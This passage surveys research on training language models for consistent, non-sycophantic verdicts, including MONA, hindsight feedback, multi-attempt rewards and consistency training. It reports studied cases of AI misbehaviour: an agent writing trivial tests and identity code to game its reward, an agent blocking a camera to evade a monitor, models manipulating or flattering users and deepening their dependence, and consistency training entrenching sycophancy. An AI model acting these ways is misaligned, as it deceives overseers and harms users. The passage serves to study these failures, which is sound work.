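People often can't tell whether advice is good until they have acted on it. *RLHS* (2025) proposes that evaluators rate advice only after seeing a simulation of its consequences. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, models trained on this hindsight feedback served users better than models trained on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high.

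Rating answers in hindsight could lead the AI to give Ana and Ben the same verdict. In the earlier example, telling Ben he is right scores 0.6 in his chat, and telling him the truth scores 0.4. Suppose the flattering answer ends the friendship in half of the simulated futures, and Ben rates it 0 in those futures, while his rating of the truth stays at 0.4. Flattery now averages 0.3, so the best policy is to tell Ben the truth, and both people get the same verdict. If the friendship ends in only a quarter of the futures, flattery averages 0.45 and still scores higher than the truth.

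The method therefore depends on what the simulation predicts and on whether people regret flattery once they see its results. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss consequences that develop over many stages. A quarrel between friends is likely to have such consequences.

### Several attempts, one sum

Some researchers extend the sum of rewards beyond a single attempt at a task. LaMer, a method from Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gives an agent up to three attempts at the same problem. After a failure, the agent writes a note on what went wrong. The next attempt starts from the same position, with the note and a record of the earlier attempts in the prompt. An action in attempt n gets the return

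G = g(n) + γ · g(n+1) + γ² · g(n+2) + …

Here g(n) is the reward from that action to the end of the current attempt, g(n+1) is the reward from the whole of the next attempt, and γ is a discount, normally 0.6. If an agent fails twice and then succeeds, receiving a reward of 1, its actions in the third attempt earn 1, those in the second earn 0.6 and those in the first earn 0.36.

Scoring attempts together can make an informative attempt worth more than a safe one. Suppose an agent has two attempts, and a success on the second counts 0.6 times as much as a success on the first. A cautious first attempt succeeds 50 per cent of the time but teaches the agent little, so after a failure the second succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. A more exploratory first attempt succeeds 40 per cent of the time, but after a failure the second succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The cautious approach is worth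 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.53, and the exploratory one is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.72. If only the first attempt were rewarded, the cautious approach would score higher.

Jiang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper and a simulated online shop. The table compares LaMer's success rates with those of the strongest ordinary reinforcement-learning method they tried.

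| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

Within three attempts, LaMer gained 11.8, 19.3 and 13.9 percentage points. It did worse on the first attempt in two of the three tasks, as expected if it had learned to use that attempt to gather information. Both methods used the same number of attempts per update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts must run one after another.

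*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewards improvement instead. Each attempt earns its score minus the score of the previous attempt. If three attempts score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, they earn 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to the last score, 0.9. Before any discounting, the total depends only on the final score, so the agent can use early attempts to experiment without lowering its total. In the online shop, MAGE's success rate rose from 66.4 per cent on the first attempt to 100 per cent by the fifth.

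Yang and colleagues also trained the agent to play noughts and crosses and a simplified form of poker against opponents that each had a fixed strategy. The agent played three games in a row against the same opponent without being told its strategy, and had to find a weakness and exploit it. In the final game of noughts and crosses, it succeeded 67.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for LaMer and 41.4 per cent for the best ordinary method. In poker it only matched the best ordinary method.

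LaMer and MAGE reward success at tasks, and neither rewards steady values. MAGE trains an agent to treat each opponent differently, which is right for poker. If a company applied the same method to users and scored each user's satisfaction after the third chat, training would reward the model for using the first two to learn what that person likes to hear, which in Ben's case might be that he is right.

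### One history for each user

LaMer scores all the attempts with one sum, so they form one long episode. A score for everything that passes between a model and one user over a year would likewise make that year one episode. Training would then maximise an average over users' histories instead of over prompts, so the earlier algebra still applies as long as Ana's history doesn't affect Ben's. The longer score still can't make "always side with Ana" and "always side with Ben" both better than the model contradicting itself, because no score includes what the model told both people.

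Scoring several sessions together can reward a model for being consistent with one person. Suppose Ana asks about the cottage in March and again in June, with no new facts. A joint score for both chats can deduct a point if the verdicts differ. But a model that sides with whoever is asking could still get full marks for consistency with each person, by telling Ana both times that she is right and telling Ben both times that he is right.

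Memory could make this worse. If the model has a record of flattering Ben in March, telling him the truth in June would count as a reversal. Repeating the flattery would then score higher, unless the grader excused the model for correcting a mistake. Scoring a longer history for each person also wouldn't detect the conflict between what Ana and Ben heard, because the developer would have to score both people's conversations together.

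### The case for keeping credit short

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue for shortening the span over which an action earns credit. They worry about multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward through an undesirable plan that needs at least two steps to work. A longer span lets training find more of these plans, and a person checking each step may see nothing wrong.

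MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It treats each step of a task in the same way:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. An overseer judges how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what it actually leads to.
3. The algorithm adds this approval to any immediate reward.
4. It updates the weights using that total alone, so no later reward counts towards the action.

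For the first action in a task with T steps, the two kinds of credit are

- ordinary training: r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T
- MONA: r₁ + approval₁

The agent can still learn long plans, because an overseer will approve of a sensible first step. But training encourages only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. If a step is useful only because it makes cheating possible later, the agent gets no reward for it.

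Farquhar and colleagues tested this on programming. Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The ordinary and MONA agents received the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward the code earned later.

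After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent that had to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list. It then wrote code that returned its input unchanged, which passed all ten tests. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more reward in training but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

The difference arises because ordinary training credits the tests with the reward for the code as well as the judge's score, while MONA uses only the judge's score, which counted a tenth as much. Suppose all the tests are correct, and the agent's code passes every test in a trivial set but only 70 per cent of a varied set. Ignoring the length penalty, ordinary training gives the trivial tests a credit of 1.1 (0.1 + 1.0) and the varied ones 0.8 (0.1 + 0.7). MONA gives both sets 0.1. It doesn't favour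 the varied tests, but it gives the agent no reason to stop writing them, so the model's existing habits can survive.

The setting was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training. They believe this affected what the model explored and learned.

### Blocking the camera

Another experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four grid. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. The agent can score twice by first pushing a box in front of the camera to block its view, then getting both boxes into the hole.

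For MONA, the researchers calculated each move's approval from how well an agent that plays as intended would do after that move. The table shows the share of games that ended each way after training.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These rates appear in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent reproduction. Heath re-ran a simpler version of the experiment but took these rates from the original team's released data, so they don't come from a second set of training runs.

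Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to do the task properly. But as they let the agent consider more future steps, it blocked the camera more often.

The approval in these experiments came from a policy that could already do the task properly, and real overseers won't have one. Heath tried replacing it with approval learned from examples. The best run never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. These trials ran for at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. An agent that fails most of the time has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

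### What MONA gives up, and what it can't fix

An agent trained with MONA usually earns less of the reward that developers measure, because it doesn't try to maximise the total. It can still improve on the expert who teaches it. If approval equals the reward that the expert would earn after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because the expert's choice is always among its options. But it will probably miss good plans that no overseer recognises. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have discouraged that one.

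Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, but proposed it for later systems whose plans people can't reliably check. They also disagree with the approach of *RLHS* for such systems, because an evaluator who rates simulated outcomes rewards the agent for steering those outcomes, even in ways the evaluator doesn't understand. They think the overseer should predict the consequences without seeing them, and developers should deal with flattery in other ways, such as helping overseers judge better.

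MONA's developers have pointed out that ordinary preference training is already close to MONA. A rater judges each reply by how good it looks, and later turns don't change its reward. Because these episodes are so short, Ana's chat is never scored against Ben's, but the chatbot also has little incentive to plan across many turns. A developer who lengthens the episodes to get steadier behaviour gives up some of this protection against long-term planning.

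MONA doesn't by itself help in the case of Ana and Ben, because the AI can flatter Ben in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example of a problem their method can't solve. An overseer could approve of telling Ben the truth because it will serve him better in the long run, but that improvement would come from the overseer's judgement, which a rater in ordinary preference training could also apply. The agent also still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

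### When the model can change the user

Over many sessions, a model's replies can change the person who rates them. Suppose Ben is annoyed with Ana. If the model gives a balanced reply, he rates it 0.6 today and doesn't change, so he will probably rate each of his next three chats 0.6 too. If the model feeds his resentment, he rates the reply only 0.5 today because it makes him uncomfortable. But he becomes more dependent on the model's support and rates each of the next three chats 0.9.

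If only today's chat counts, the balanced reply scores higher. With LaMer's discount factor of 0.6, the later chats have a combined weight of 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216, or about 1.18. The balanced reply is worth 0.6 + 0.6 × 1.18 = 1.31, and feeding the resentment is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.18 = 1.56. In this example, feeding Ben's resentment scores higher at any discount factor above about 0.25.

Recommendation systems face the same incentive, and Krueger and colleagues built it into their simulated news recommender. Heath describes how a system that maximises clicks or viewing time could gradually shift people's tastes towards more engaging and polarising material. Each recommendation may look harmless. MONA's short horizon suits this problem because the shift takes many steps, but someone would still have to define an approval signal that measures real value to the user.

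That is hard when the user's values are changing. Suppose Ben would have said in March that he wanted candour, but in June, after months of flattery, he says he wants support. The flattery was a failure by his March standards but a success by his June standards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll and colleagues, mathematically compares eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when it can influence people's preferences. Each definition either allowed influence that people wouldn't want or made the AI too cautious. Carroll and colleagues also found that a shorter horizon can help, but only in part.

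One reason is that a model doesn't need to make anyone vulnerable if some users are vulnerable already. In the therapy-chat experiment by Williams and colleagues, some users were gullible from the start. A short horizon removes the reward for making Ben easier to please next month, but it leaves the reward for exploiting any weakness he has today. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad replies. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

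A model rewarded for Ben's satisfaction over a whole year might learn to influence him in a good way, by patiently explaining why he owes Ana the £200 until he agreed and was glad to have settled it. It would then give Ana and Ben the same, correct verdict. But the model would get the same reward for wearing Ben down or misleading him about the facts, as long as he ended the year equally content. To reward explanation but not manipulation, the developer would have to score how the model changed Ben's mind as well as how he felt afterwards.

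## Can agreement between separate conversations be rewarded directly?

A developer can sample one reply to Ana and one to Ben, show both to a single grader to check for conflicts, and add a bonus when the verdicts are compatible. This is a consistency reward, a training score that compares a model's answers to two or more separate prompts. It isn't a per-interaction reward, so it isn't covered by the proof that no score for single conversations can reward agreement without favoring a particular verdict.

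### A bonus for matching verdicts

Call the bonus c. In the earlier example Ana is in the right, siding with the user earns 0.6, and giving the right verdict earns 0.4. With the bonus, the totals are

| Verdict given to Ana | Verdict given to Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is right | Ben is right | 1.6 |
| Ana is right | Ana is right | 1.4 + c |
| Ben is right | Ben is right | 0.6 + c |
| Ben is right | Ana is right | 0.4 |

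The truthful, consistent model scores higher once c exceeds 0.2. The bonus also helps a developer who has no opinion about the cottage. If every verdict otherwise earns the same reward, each consistent policy scores c higher than each inconsistent one.

A bigger bonus isn't always better. Once c exceeds 1, telling both people that Ben is right (0.6 + c) also scores higher than siding with each narrator (1.6). It never scores higher than telling both the truth, but a model that starts with that answer would lose points by correcting only one of its two verdicts, so training that improves a policy in small steps could get stuck.

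Now suppose the model says "Ana is right" with probability p in Ana's chat and q in Ben's. The software draws the two replies separately, so the verdicts match with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

In Ben's chat, telling the truth then earns c(2p − 1) − 0.2 more reward than flattery, where c is the bonus for matching verdicts and p is the probability that the model tells Ana she is right. If p is 1/2, the bonus favours neither verdict for Ben, since each is equally likely to match. If p is close to 1, almost the full bonus favours the truth. In the earlier calculation with β at 0.1, the verdicts matched about 55 per cent of the time after training. A bonus of 0.5 would raise that to about 99 per cent.

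### When averages mislead

The bonus multiplies a probability from one chat by a probability from another, so it falls outside the best-understood part of reinforcement learning. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies goals that depend on a policy's overall pattern of behaviour, such as exploring evenly or matching an expert's habits. Some of these goals cannot be written as a fixed reward. The paper instead sets a new reward in every round, based on what the policy has done so far, and trains on it with an ordinary algorithm. The average of the policies from all the rounds approaches the best possible policy.

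That guarantee requires the goal to be convex, which roughly means that a blend of two policies must do at least as well as the average of their two results. Agreement fails this test. "Always side with Ana" and "always side with Ben" each produce matching verdicts every time, but an even blend of them picks a side at random in each chat, so the verdicts match only half the time. For goals that aren't convex, the method of Zahavy and colleagues gives upper and lower bounds on the best achievable result, but it doesn't guarantee reaching that result. A developer can still train on the bonus and may well get a good model.

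Averages cause a different problem when people use a model only a few times. Researchers usually judge a policy by its average behaviour over infinitely many runs. For an ordinary reward this is harmless, because the expected score of a single run equals the long-run average. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, show that for other goals, a policy whose average behaviour scores well can still do badly in the runs that actually happen. Their example is a trading strategy, which its owner can try in the real market only once. They also prove a limit on how much performance a developer can lose by optimising the long-run average instead. Quadrupling the number of runs halves this limit, because it shrinks with the square root of that number.

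Suppose Ana and Ben each ask the model, in separate chats, which of them is right, and the model tosses a coin in each chat. They would get opposite verdicts half the time. Yet over thousands of such chats, both would hear "Ana is right" about half the time, so their averages would nearly match. With 100 chats on each side, the shares of verdicts favoring Ana would typically differ by about 6 percentage points.

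### Comparing answers as the model learns

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, built a reward that compares averages of this kind, though separately for each question. They took multiple-choice questions and made a second version of each with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as an argument that the user has read somewhere. The model answered each version 128 times. An answer to the hinted version then earned

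reward = −(p_hint − p_plain) · (T − p_hint)

T is 1 if the answer follows the hint and 0 if it doesn't, and the two p's are the shares of answers that pick the hinted option with and without the hint. If those shares are 40 per cent and 5 per cent, an answer that follows the hint gets a reward of −0.21 and any other answer gets +0.14. Both rewards shrink to zero as the two shares converge.

The researchers trained two open models on 64 questions with one kind of hint, then tested them on much harder questions with that hint and five other kinds, including worked examples with wrong answers. On average, both models followed the unfamiliar hints less often than before training, so the gain carried over to new questions and new kinds of hints, though only within multiple choice.

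Even if the model picks the hinted option equally often in both versions, its two answers can differ. If it picks that option 5 per cent of the time in each version, only one answer in a pair will be the hinted option about 10 per cent of the time. If it picks it 50 per cent of the time, that rises to half the time. This matters little when the hinted option is wrong and both rates should be low, but it would matter a great deal on a disputed question where the model has no settled view.

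A reward can instead compare the answers themselves. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) does this for systems that look up documents before answering. In training, the model answered six wordings of the same question, four times each. The reward for each answer was its average similarity to a sample of the answers to the other wordings. Similarity was measured by overlap in words and phrases, which is crude but takes little compute, and that matters when every training step needs hundreds of comparisons.

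One experiment used trivia questions and Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, to separate the effect of rewarding agreement from the effect of rewarding correct answers. Accuracy was the share of outputs that contained the right answer, and agreement was the share of answer pairs that another model judged consistent.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 73.0% |
| Correct answers only | 60.4% | 75.0% |
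| Agreement only | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Both | 68.0% | 81.8% |

Rewarding correct answers one at a time made the model slightly more consistent, as expected from the algebra for single conversations. Rewarding agreement increased consistency three times as much and hardly changed accuracy.

For questions that need a paragraph-length answer and have no single right one, the researchers rewarded only agreement. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, agreement rose from 62.8 to 72.7 per cent on one collection of questions and from 53.2 to 59.3 per cent on another. Accuracy rose by 4 points on the first and fell by 2 on the second. Training on either collection also made the model more consistent on the other. But every pair in these experiments was a rewording by a neutral questioner, so the experiments did not test whether the model stays consistent when asked about a dispute from opposite sides.

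Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, came a little closer, because their paired prompts differed in who was asking. One prompt asked which colleges to choose for a master's degree in AI and added "I am a boy", and the other added "I am a girl". They trained a one-billion-parameter model to give equally informative answers to both, and report less variation on questions about jobs and investments. But they measured information by entropy, which captures how much information an answer contains and not which information, so two lists of entirely different colleges could score as equal.

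### Agreeing with an earlier answer

Other methods fix one answer in advance and train the model to match it on other prompts. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes one example. The model first answers a plain question. It is then trained, by imitation rather than reward, to give the same answer when the user favours a wrong option ("I like answer A, but what do you think?"). The researchers also tried a variant that trains the network's internal activity on the two prompts, rather than its written answers, to be more alike.

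Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally on questions from an exam not used in training. In Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, the internal method raised the share of answers that resisted the user's suggestion from 49 to 64 per cent. The method that trains on words was much better at stopping jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. On one test set it cut successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked harmful. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* extends the approach to other parts of the network and to other faults, including expressions of frustration.

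To apply this to the quarrel, a developer could write a fair account of both sides that names neither party as the user. The model's verdict on that account would become the target in both Ana's chat and Ben's.

In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (November 2026) asked six judge models, which grade other models, whether a chatbot's reply broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec. Each judge saw the rules either all together or one at a time in separate calls. If breaking one rule counts as breaking the rulebook, the two procedures should agree, but they disagreed on 40 to 80 per cent of scenarios, almost always because the judge was more lenient when it saw all the rules. In one scenario, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the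 rule on regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw the whole set.

Liao and colleagues then trained one judge, Gemma-4-31B, with reinforcement learning. The reward for a verdict on the whole rulebook was the estimated probability that it matched the verdict implied by the model's own rule-by-rule judgments, which they had collected before training. On scenarios held back from training, inconsistency fell from 70.9 to 37.5 per cent. As intended, the judge mostly changed its verdicts on the whole rulebook (36.4 per cent of them) rather than its verdicts on single rules (3.7 per cent). A developer could equally well train the single-rule verdicts to match the overall one, they note, so somebody has to decide which should change.

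The target stays fixed while the model learns, so the score for each new verdict depends on that verdict alone. Strictly, this is a per-interaction reward again. Comparing conversations only determines which answer to reward, which raters would otherwise decide. The fixed target makes training simpler, but the result can't be better than the answer the developer chose as the target.

Some methods with "consistency" in their names never compare separate conversations. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to play a patient, a student or a chat partner, because models tend to drift out of character. For example, a simulated patient with depression might cheer up completely after one kind remark. A judge model compared each line with the written description of the character or with earlier lines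 in the same dialogue, and its score was the reward. Inconsistency fell by more than 55 per cent. The tests used new conversations with characters from training, so the figure doesn't show how well the training would work for unfamiliar characters. Two dialogues with the same patient could still conflict on anything the description leaves out, such as whether she has a sister.

### Bad ways to agree

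A model can give the same answer in every conversation and be wrong each time. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems* warns that a system that is always wrong in the same way may seem more authoritative than one whose answers vary. If Ana and Ben find that their answers match, they will probably trust the answer more, whether or not it is correct.

A model can also agree with itself by avoiding the question. If it answered "Each of you has a point" in every quarrel, it would earn the full bonus without even working out that Ana and Ben were describing the same weekend. The usual defence is to include another score in the reward. For its open-ended questions, *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* added a penalty for moving far from the original model. Liao and colleagues checked whether their trained judge had become consistent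 by giving one answer to everything, and found that it still answered "yes", "no" and "unsure".

A model could also ignore details it ought to notice. If Ben mentions that a friend of Ana's took his place and paid for it, the verdict should change. Prabhune and colleagues propose that answers should match when the prompts are materially the same and differ only for explicit, legitimate reasons. For example, an answer about which repairs a warranty covers shouldn't depend on who asks, but medical advice should change if the patient is pregnant. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to ignore irrelevant details might learn to ignore too much, and that their tests for this weren't exhaustive.

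All of this depends on whoever chooses the pairs. In the retrieval experiments, a model asked to reword questions turned one about a person's nationality into one about ethnic background. The model did much better when it was also given the correct answer as a guide. On one set of questions, accuracy was 37.0 per cent for the original wordings, 36.4 per cent for the guided rewordings and 27.4 per cent for the unguided ones, many of which had in effect become different questions.

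A quarrel has no known correct answer to guide someone rewording it. Wang found that many of the ELEPHANT retellings had lost important details. Rewarding a model for giving the same verdict on both versions in those pairs would teach it to disregard facts that matter. A careful developer would have to check that both versions contain the same facts, but deciding which facts matter already requires a view about who is right.

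### Could coherence make a bad model worse?

Training a model to agree with itself could strengthen its faults along with its good habits. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models that they had trained to misbehave in one of four ways. They applied seven methods, including the two that Irpan and colleagues used. The table shows how often training reduced each fault across methods and the average change under the method that matches internal activity.

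| Fault | Runs in which it fell | Change with internal matching |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Relying on a misleading shortcut | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani suggest that the difference lies in how stable each fault is. Their reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways, so training had no single habit to reinforce. The sycophantic models nearly always followed the same pattern of validation and praise.

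This seems to contradict the DeepMind result, but the two studies started with different kinds of models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary chatbots, which mostly answer well when the prompt doesn't pressure them. Africa and Mani used sycophantic models, which often gave flattering answers even to the plain prompts, and those answers became the training targets.

Rewarding agreement also accounts for only part of the good results. As a control, Africa and Mani trained models on a single self-generated answer to each prompt, with no comparison or selection. Reward hacking still fell in 70 per cent of runs, while sycophancy stayed about the same. Retraining on the model's own text therefore seems to explain much of the improvement, and selecting among answers seems to explain the rise in sycophancy. Selecting answers with an outside reward model had similar effects, so the problem isn't specific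 to rewarding agreement.

A broader objection is that coherence is part of what would make an advanced AI dangerous. A model that pursues bad aims in one conversation but not the next can do only limited harm. If developers train it to pursue the same aims in every conversation, they may turn occasional faults into a steady purpose. On this view, researchers should make models more coherent only to study them, not for use in products.

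One reply is that an incoherent model isn't safe, because its faults can go unnoticed, as they did in the model that misbehaved on fishing trips but not on road trips. A similar fault can follow inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that some bad behaviour is acceptable. Jose and Stastny found that this can stop the behaviour from spreading. However, the behaviour may return when a later prompt resembles the training prompt. In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah reduced this problem with few resources by training the model to behave the same way with and without such prompts.

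Another reply is that if models will unify their values anyway as they grow more capable, it is better for this to happen early and gradually, while researchers can still identify and correct those values. A model can also give consistent verdicts without having any goals that extend beyond a single chat.

These replies work best for narrow training on a model whose ordinary behaviour is already good. In one comparison, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in pretrained Llama models but barely changed it in versions that had already had instruction and preference training. Africa and Mani therefore advise developers to address sycophancy before consistency training and to retest the model afterwards. They didn't test models that deceive their developers, but they expect deception to be a coherent, goal-directed fault. If they are right, deception would be among the faults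 this training is most likely to strengthen, and a deceptive model's answers to plain prompts might look fine.
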